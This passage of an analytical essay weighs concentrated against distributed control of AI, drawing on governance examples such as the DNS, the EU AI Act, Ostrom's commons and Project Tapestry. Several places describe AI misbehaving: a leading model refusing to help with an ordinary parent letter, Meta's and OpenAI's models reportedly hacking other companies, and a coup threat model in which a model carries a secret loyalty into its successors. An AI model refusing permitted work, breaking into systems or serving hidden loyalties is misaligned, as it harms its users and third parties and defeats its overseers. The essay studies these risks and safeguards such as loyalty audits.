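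Voluntary restraint has sometimes worked. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines. AI developers have more money at stake and more rivals in other countries, so a similar pause would be harder to maintain.

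*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people behave in these situations through eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. People took risky actions too often, frequently because the action looked slightly better than the alternative on their own information, even though others might know more. Fear of being solely responsible for a disaster reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Keeping a dangerous model in a few hands may therefore help in two ways, because fewer people could release it and each of them would be more careful.

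*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether more conformity would have improved history, although people may remember the successes better than the failures. But these cases are poor guides to releasing a dangerous model. Doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong, whereas a model may be impossible to withdraw once released. The essay also accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution.

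### Whether a few companies are easier to bind

A government can negotiate with a few companies, but not with everyone who has downloaded a model. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let American officials test their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates these reviews, which assess the risks of cyberattacks, misuse and other threats to national security.

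A small group of large companies can also lobby effectively. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models. An earlier version had allowed 90 days for this voluntary review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final one allowed 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the order also didn't require companies to share information about their latest models.

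Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how strict such an arrangement is. In August the White House said it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only selected companies would know the details. There may be security reasons for hiding some of the tests, but outsiders who can't read the standards can't judge whether a company has met them or whether the government treats all companies alike.

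### How control of AI could turn into control of a country

The most serious objection to keeping AI in a few hands is that the people who control the strongest AI could use it to take over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that would-be dictators have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, their refusal would matter much less.

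They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which might survive as the model helps to build its successors and as governments and armies adopt them. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning. Their proposed safeguards include auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems, so that each can monitor the others.

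Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and the argument depends on AI that can replace a large part of a government or army. But anyone who expects such AI will find the risk hard to dismiss. Monitoring doesn't help if the person monitoring the model is the one abusing it, and someone who can withdraw a model from everyone else can also keep it for themselves.

Central control also causes everyday problems, because one bad decision affects everyone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complains that a leading model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Someone with a choice of models could have used another one.

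### Naam, Zuckerberg and Altman on spreading AI widely

The technologist and author Ramez Naam makes one of the fuller cases for putting AI in many hands in *Two AI futures to choose from*. He contrasts a "singleton" world, where safety depends on one extremely powerful and well-designed AI, with a "plural" world, where almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, as with every earlier technology, but thinks it would avoid the concentration of power behind some of the last century's greatest catastrophes.

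Interviewed in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) adds that wide access lets defenders secure their own systems and that people could have different companies' AIs check one another. Naam considers competition among several closed developers much less risky than having only one, and thinks open-weight models reduce the danger of monopoly further. Having AIs check one another would help, but models from rival companies often make the same mistakes, so ten of them may provide far fewer than ten independent checks.

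Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want tight control, because history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. Naam would reconsider given good reason to believe that a model by itself posed a material risk of extinction, but evidence that a model can cause extinction may arrive too late to act on. Some researchers already believe the risk is material. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. That fear doesn't settle who should have the models, since both a government and a terrorist group could misuse them.

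Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, Zuckerberg thinks the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but widespread access would lead to stronger defences everywhere. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous outcome would be for developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

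Masnick (2026), in *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI*, thinks that giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer would be more likely to start a legal arms race. Equal access to AI could still lead to harm. If everyone had a superintelligent biologist, vaccine developers would have better tools, but so would anyone trying to start an epidemic. One reader replied to Naam that a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not be safe.

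Zuckerberg also describes how the balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much out of each unit of computing power. If its owner had 2 percent of the world's compute, that share would be worth 200 units against 98 for everybody else, or about two-thirds of the total. Zuckerberg hopes that several developers would reach this stage at about the same time, and that they would build enough compute to devote most of it to individual users' goals. Nobody can guarantee the timing, and devoting the compute to users depends on a few companies keeping their word, which is the kind of dependence Zuckerberg wants to avoid.

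Much of the plan also spreads the use of AI without spreading control. Billions of people would have a personal agent that follows their own goals, but Meta would build the agents, run many of them and set their legal and safety limits. Zuckerberg promises that Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review each release. The open-weight models would shift more control to users, who could run and alter them without Meta. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta announced one such model, Muse Glimmer, alongside the essay and promised another within weeks.

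Two weeks later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a similar warning in a podcast interview. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears*, quotes him as wanting people to "deeply control the future". Altman also worries about AI escaping human control, but he fears that people frightened of this will give up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley takes this as a reference to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants governments to regulate AI more strictly.

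All of these executives would gain commercially if others took their advice. Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, and free models could weaken the rivals that charge for theirs. Masnick, who agrees with Zuckerberg about openness, observes that Zuckerberg recognised the dangers of concentrated power at almost exactly the time Meta lost that power. Meta also promised to connect its social network Threads to an open standard, then largely stopped work on this once Threads succeeded. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed and would benefit from lighter regulation. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and restrictions on such models would protect its sales. Naam, a clean-energy investor who spent 13 years at Microsoft, has a less obvious stake. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they do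 make their agreement or disagreement weak evidence about what is safe.

### Whether defence keeps pace with attack

Wide access protects people only if defenders can act on it in time. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in the software that runs hospital scanners. Attackers need 10 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, while the software's maker and the hospitals need 40 days to find the flaw, fix it and update the scanners. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the hospitals are exposed for 30 days. Giving the maker access 30 days early would prevent that exposure.

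In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a chosen group of companies and other organisations that maintain important software first access to its Mythos model. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. According to Wheatley, Amodei warned in June that it could do great damage to banks, infrastructure and national security in the wrong hands.

A restricted release is a compromise that lets one company decide who gets protected first. Large software makers are obvious choices, because a single fix from them can protect millions of users. But a hospital may also depend on a program written by a firm with six employees, which is unlikely to be given early access. Zuckerberg argues that broad access is the way to secure the many systems like this one. He also wants developers to give governments unfinished versions of new models so that officials can start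 repairing critical systems before release. That would help with power grids and perhaps large hospitals, but the small firm would still have to wait.

Restricting a model also gives defenders only a temporary head start. Open-weight models have been about six or seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, so attackers will probably have something comparable to Mythos within a year, even if Anthropic never releases it more widely. The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities.

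Recent incidents give some support to both sides. Zuckerberg says that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used widely available ones to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. But *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that his essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, so a large developer's involvement evidently does not guarantee safety.

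It is hard to tell from such incidents whether criminals do more harm with open or closed models. Anthropic could describe the 2025 hacking campaign in detail because it had a record of the requests. If another group ran the same kind of campaign with a downloaded model, investigators might find the damage without learning which model the attackers used. Public reports will therefore tend to understate the misuse of open-weight models, even if they include every successful attack.

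In computer security, defenders can expect to benefit from wide access to AI eventually, because they can repair a flaw permanently. Zuckerberg hopes that AI will one day prove most of the world's software secure. Defence is harder in biology, where an attacker needs only one harmful organism, while defenders may have to develop and test a vaccine and distribute it to hundreds of millions of people. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there are few precedents for judging this risk, and proposes controlling the physical production of dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of treatments. Controls on materials would help no matter who had the models, since an attacker with excellent instructions still needs a laboratory. But if those controls failed, a developer that had released its model's weights could not cut off access to the instructions.

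## Which functions should be central and which should be spread out?

An ecosystem can centralise some functions and decentralise others, so it makes more sense to decide who controls each function than to pick one arrangement for all of them. The forty hospitals need a single list of names for their AI agents, because two agents with the same name could cause dangerous mix-ups. Each hospital can keep control of its own images, since it already holds them and knows what its patients agreed to.

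Central control suits a function when everyone needs the same answer or when one participant's mistake would hurt the others. Local control suits it when needs differ or when participants know things that are hard to pass on. Many functions have some of both, and it often helps to split them. The hospitals might end up with something like this:

| Function | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Names and identity | One shared register, but each hospital names its own systems | Names must be unique |
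| Technical standards | A joint body of hospitals and vendors | Incompatible formats make it hard to change vendor |
| Safety rules | A common minimum that any hospital can exceed | One hospital's weak security can expose the rest |
| Training | One coordinator for each shared model | Somebody has to choose the design and combine the updates |
| Running models | Each hospital, with a second provider for failover | Separate installations are less likely to fail together |
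| Data | Each hospital | Consent and local law differ |
| Appeals | People who did not make the original decision | An operator shouldn't judge complaints about itself |

Training is the hardest of these functions to spread out, as the federated projects showed. But hospitals can tolerate a powerful coordinator if each may leave at any time with a copy of the model. Useful questions about a real arrangement are therefore who can change the rules, who can leave and what they would lose by leaving, and which parts still have a single owner.

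### Subsidiarity and Ostrom's conditions

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only when lower ones can't do the job well enough. The EU's treaties apply it wherever the EU and its member states share responsibility. The EU may act only if the member states can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. By the same test, even if forty hospitals are bad at testing AI models, a ministry should take over the job only if it would do it better.

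Oates's theorem describes when local decisions are at least as good as central ones. Subsidiarity adds that whoever wants to centralise bears the burden of proof. This rule works poorly if the higher authority also decides whether it has met that burden.

Polycentric governance goes further than a choice between two levels. Many centres of decision-making overlap, each with some independence, under a few shared rules. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how communities run fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many of these arrangements failed, but some have lasted for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

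- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users organise themselves.
- Large systems have several layers, with small groups nested inside bigger ones.

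Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared water in this way for almost a thousand years. Associations of irrigators divide the water within each canal and watch their own members. Disputes go to a water court that has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

The conditions apply well to a computing cluster that the forty hospitals share. Processors are like water, because one hospital's research job delays the analysis of another's biopsies, and everyone affected is a member. The conditions apply less well to a model's weights. Copying a model doesn't use it up, so the danger is misuse rather than overuse, and the victims may be people outside the group, whom self-governing users have much less reason to protect.

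### Chalmers's case for many authorities

In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers uses Ostrom's work to argue for a particular kind of decentralisation. Chalmers criticises proposals to replace corporate AI with small models that communities own and govern. One such proposal, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, is for workers, communities, cooperatives and public institutions to take back the infrastructure at every layer.

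Chalmers asks who would count as the community. The people who turn up to meetings are usually activists, academics and professionals, so a small organised group could easily take over. Somebody would also have to pay for compute, enforce common standards and settle disputes between communities, and Chalmers doubts that voluntary agreements could do all this.

The essay's alternative is that no single body, whether a state, a company or a community, should have authority over everything. Cancer doctors should largely govern AI in cancer medicine because they learn how it behaves by using it. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital's purchasing department could reject the tool. Governments would handle what these bodies can't, such as securing frontier models' weights and setting thresholds for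 dangerous capabilities. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises this as bounded decentralisation with constitutional guardrails.

This would require developers to satisfy several authorities, so capturing one regulator would not be enough. It would not reduce the number of companies that make frontier models, as Chalmers accepts. The authorities would also not be independent of one another if they all relied on the same safety test.

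One reader raised another problem in a comment on the essay. Ostrom's fishermen wanted the fish to last, but taxi drivers might declare self-driving cars unsafe to keep their jobs. Pathologists could have the same conflict of interest over diagnostic AI, so a hospital should be able to appeal against a professional body's decision to someone outside the profession.

### How the Domain Name System divides control

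The Domain Name System combines a small central function with many independent operators. When someone in Berlin looks up a hospital whose address ends in .de, their internet provider's server first queries one of the root servers, which refers it to DENIC, the German cooperative that runs .de. DENIC's servers refer it to the hospital's own name server, which returns the network address.

In the internet's domain name system, only the root list has to be central. It covers roughly 1,400 domain endings, such as .de and .org, and twelve organisations publish identical copies of it from many sites around the world. Internet providers also store the answers they get from the root servers for up to two days, so few people would notice if those servers were down for an hour.

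Each level of the domain name system controls only its own part. A hospital can add a server to its address without asking anyone, and DENIC sets the rules for .de. ICANN approves changes to the root list, and the American company Verisign enters them. The American government supervised this work until 2016, when ICANN's stakeholder groups took over.

In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the system working, not to impose sanctions. Whether or not that was right, a central body with such a narrow job is less tempting to capture.

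Anybody can leave the main DNS root by setting up a different one, and a few groups have done so, but almost nobody else can find their names. Some parts of the DNS also have a single operator. Verisign, for example, runs .com under a contract that limits its prices, and a company that dislikes Verisign can't move its .com name to another operator.

Operators can be single points of failure too. In October 2016 an attack on Dyn, a company that answered domain name queries for many large websites, made Twitter, Netflix and others hard to reach, even though the root servers kept working. Control was decentralised, so each website could choose its own operator, but too many had chosen Dyn.

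### Should the world have one AI institution?

The same question arises for the bodies that make rules about AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, look for an answer in the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They define centralisation as putting a set of AI issues under one global institution, so their conclusions are about international bodies, not about who owns or runs models.

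Two of their six considerations favour a central institution. One is political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental governance has no comparable centre, and treaties have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

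The other is efficient participation. Small countries and charities can't afford to send experts to dozens of separate meetings, while large companies can.

Centralisation has three drawbacks. First, central institutions are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts, but a round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months and involved 125 parties. The later round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties doesn't explain the whole delay. Second, if a single institution fails or a lobby captures it, there may be nothing to take its place. Third, strict rules put countries off joining, so there is a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's consent.

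The last two, forum shopping and coordination, depend on design. Forum shopping means taking an issue to the body most likely to give the desired answer. Rich countries did this when they moved talks on intellectual property to the WTO despite poorer countries' protests, but campaigners against landmines also did it when they left a deadlocked forum and obtained a ban elsewhere. Coordination can come from a centre or grow out of separate bodies, though separate trade agreements took decades to develop into the WTO.

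Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They use cases as illustrations and don't systematically count successes and failures, so the cases are more useful for identifying risks than for judging how likely each one is.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act is a partial test, because it centralises some functions and leaves others to the 27 member countries. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring.

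Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections or a withdrawal from the market, and impose fines, as the Chinese business news service Yicai reported that month. It also accepts complaints from the public, whistleblowers, and companies that build on a general-purpose model.

Suppose the forty hospitals are in several EU countries and their diagnostic tool is built on a general-purpose model. If the model's developer gives the tool's vendor poor documentation, the vendor can complain to the AI Office. If the tool itself is unsafe, the hospitals would normally go to a national authority. A fault that comes partly from the model and partly from the tool could leave each regulator waiting for the other to act.

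The central part of the EU's system looks good so far on political power and efficiency. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Few national regulators acting alone could expect much of an answer from such companies.

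*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at only 36 people, though. Split among 27 countries, that would be 1.3 people each, so pooling them makes sense, but nobody else makes up for what a single understaffed office misses. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes wider criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

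The national authorities have been slower than the centre, which is not the pattern that Cihon and colleagues feared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission about their contact points. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, also postponed the shared rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels has only given itself more time.

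A developer of general-purpose models can't choose a lenient regulator within the EU, because there is only one, but a company selling a high-risk system could still start in a country with a weak authority. Outside the EU, the bigger problem is getting enough countries under the same regulator. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU, but the United States opposes international regulation.

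The EU is an easier case than the world, since it has courts and can bind its members. Its Parliament and national governments can jointly amend the Act. A developer can avoid the Act by leaving a very large market, but a hospital can't opt out. The Commission, a political body, is still the only enforcer for general-purpose models, and it also negotiates trade with the countries where most of the developers are based.

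### The proposals in *The Digital Gorilla*

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose dividing authority more deliberately, on the model of the American constitution. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and companies. They mean that these systems' decisions now shape what others can do, not that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood.

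The proposed central functions are meant to provide stability. They include independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, bans on AI in decisions such as criminal sentencing, public AI infrastructure, and a duty on organisations that deploy AI to act in the interests of the people affected. The proposed distributed functions leave room for experiment. Communities could refuse an AI system after assessing its effects, and open, public and private developers would compete. Humans could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and any authority given to AI would expire unless renewed.

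The list is useful even for readers who reject the idea of AI as an actor. A local veto causes little trouble when it covers only local use, since one hospital's refusal doesn't stop the other thirty-nine. Extending the veto to urgent security fixes for a shared model would be a mistake.

The labels are less convincing, because a human override or an expiry date works locally but a central law would probably have to require it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also offer no test of whether their design works better than existing regulation. They recognise one likely failure, "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. To prevent it, they propose keeping the central bodies small and giving them real authority.

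### Common protocols and registries for agents

Agents from different organisations need a common way to communicate. Singh and colleagues want decentralised AI to develop as the internet did, with open standards at each layer, so that anyone who follows them can take part. A central orchestrator would require everyone's interests to align with its own.

Two such standards are already in wide use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects AI models to tools and data, such as a hospital's image archive. Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, lets agents pass tasks to one another. In June 2025 Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software. That December Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up under the Linux Foundation.

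Moving a protocol to a new host doesn't automatically change who makes the decisions. When MCP moved, its existing maintainers kept control of the technical design, while the new foundation's board took charge of budgets and membership. Anyone may legally copy and alter either protocol, but if one hospital changes the message format on its own, its agents can no longer exchange messages with anyone else's. The models, clouds and tools that a protocol connects also keep their owners. A common protocol makes it easier to replace a supplier only if another supplier exists.

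An agent also needs a way to find others and check who is responsible for them. MCP's official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lists programs that offer tools to AI models. A publisher must prove that it controls the internet domain or GitHub account in the program's name, so the registry depends on the Domain Name System and on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The registry's maintainers set the rules and can remove malicious entries. Publishers can leave, and others can copy the list into their own registries, but a program missing from the main list will be harder to find.

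ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities, customer feedback and test results on a blockchain. People from the Ethereum Foundation, Google and two cryptocurrency companies proposed it in 2025. Anyone can register without permission, which also makes it easy to open many accounts and invent good feedback. The same weakness undermines some forms of token voting.

The forty hospitals could run their own registry, listing each agent, its owner and a number to call at night. If every hospital keeps a copy for two days, as internet providers do with the root list, they can keep working during a registry outage. But an agent removed from the registry for dangerous behaviour could also keep working for up to two days. Checking the registry before every task would stop the agent at once, but would make the registry a single point of failure. A sensible compromise might be to keep long-lived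 copies of the names and send urgent removals separately.

### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, is trying to divide up the training of a large model. Its *Project Tapestry* describes a shared base model that institutions in many countries would train together by federated learning. Each partner can also make its own version and own that version outright.

In the first trials, which finished in September 2026, organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained models across four sites without moving their training data. When a site dropped out, the others kept training. But for the same total amount of training, halving the number of exchanges between sites made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished first and incorporated only a couple of its partner's updates. Partners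 with weak hardware may have less influence on the shared model, even if they have an equal vote.

The trials also tested whether training on local cultural material would adapt a model to a country's values. The training changed how the model answered surveys about values but didn't significantly change how it behaved in ordinary use, so owning a local version doesn't guarantee that it will reflect local priorities.

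Project Tapestry's plan combines decentralised contributions with "centralized technical integration", so somebody at the centre will have to decide which updates to accept, even though the project promises that no single authority will control training. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* proposes reviewing updates the way open-source maintainers review code, with a record of each contribution and a way to reverse it. Christopher Nguyễn, one of the organisers, wants the design itself to prevent anyone from withdrawing the model after a change of business strategy.

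A partner that leaves should be able to keep its data and its own version, but would lose access to later improvements. On the technical website for *Project Tapestry*, the AI Alliance promises a right to exit, but a working group still has to turn the safeguards against capture into rules. The legal entity that will govern the project is still being set up. Until it exists, the Alliance, whose chairman is a director at IBM, has the most influence over the rules. The first base model may also start from another developer's open weights, in which case the partners would inherit design choices they had no part in.

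### The Decentralization Research Center's map

Tapestry is one of many attempts to build less concentrated AI. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center map nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, layer by layer. They draw on 36 interviews and case studies by three of the builders: OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI.

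The map lists working decentralised alternatives for everything except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. According to the map, most of these alternatives don't need to match the frontier and fall outside the safety debate about a few very powerful systems. That fits the evidence on open-weight models and federated learning. But a working system may have few users, and people who build alternatives have an interest in describing them favourably, so the map is better evidence that decentralised AI is possible than that it can compete.

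OpenMined's software lets researchers study data without receiving a copy, so control of the data can stay local. For example, a researcher sends a program to the hospital that holds the data, and the hospital decides whether to run it and which results to release. Every dataset still has one owner, by design. Each hospital sets its own rules and can leave by switching off its server, although it can't take back results it has already released.

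The drawback is that a researcher needs many separate permissions. If each of the forty hospitals independently approves 90 percent of requests, 36 will approve a study on average, but the chance that all forty do is about 1.5 percent (0.9⁴⁰). A joint ethics committee could approve low-risk studies for everyone and leave each hospital free to refuse the rest.

### Which complaints each arrangement addresses

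None of these arrangements gives a poor hospital many more chips, which takes money or public compute. They do more about flexibility and, in some cases, about dependence on one supplier:

| Arrangement | Single points of failure | Monopoly power | Unequal resources | Lost flexibility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Name System | Mostly, through many copies of the root list | Partly, but .com has one operator | No | Yes, owners manage their own names | Leaving the common root means losing contact with almost everyone |
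| EU division of authority | No, one office enforces the rules for general-purpose models | Partly, by limiting what large developers can do | Partly, small countries share expert staff | Partly, countries supervise many local uses | Slow rule-making and uneven national enforcement |
| Professional bodies, insurers and buyers | Partly, if they use different tests | Partly, developers must satisfy several authorities | No | Yes, rules can differ by profession | Conflicting demands and professional self-interest |
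| Agent protocols | Partly, by making suppliers easier to replace | Partly, for the same reason | No | Yes, participants choose their own agents | Changes to the standard need wide agreement |
| Agent registries | Only if participants keep copies | Partly, if rival registries can use the same list | No | Partly, others can add stricter checks | Copies delay the removal of dangerous agents |
| Project Tapestry | Partly, sites can train through a disconnection | Partly, partners own their versions | Partly, partners pool data and compute | Yes, if local adaptation works | Frequent exchanges and a powerful centre |
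| OpenMined's data access | Partly, one hospital's outage doesn't stop the others | Partly, no company collects all the data | Partly, small research groups can use data they don't own | Yes, each owner sets its own rules | Many separate permissions |
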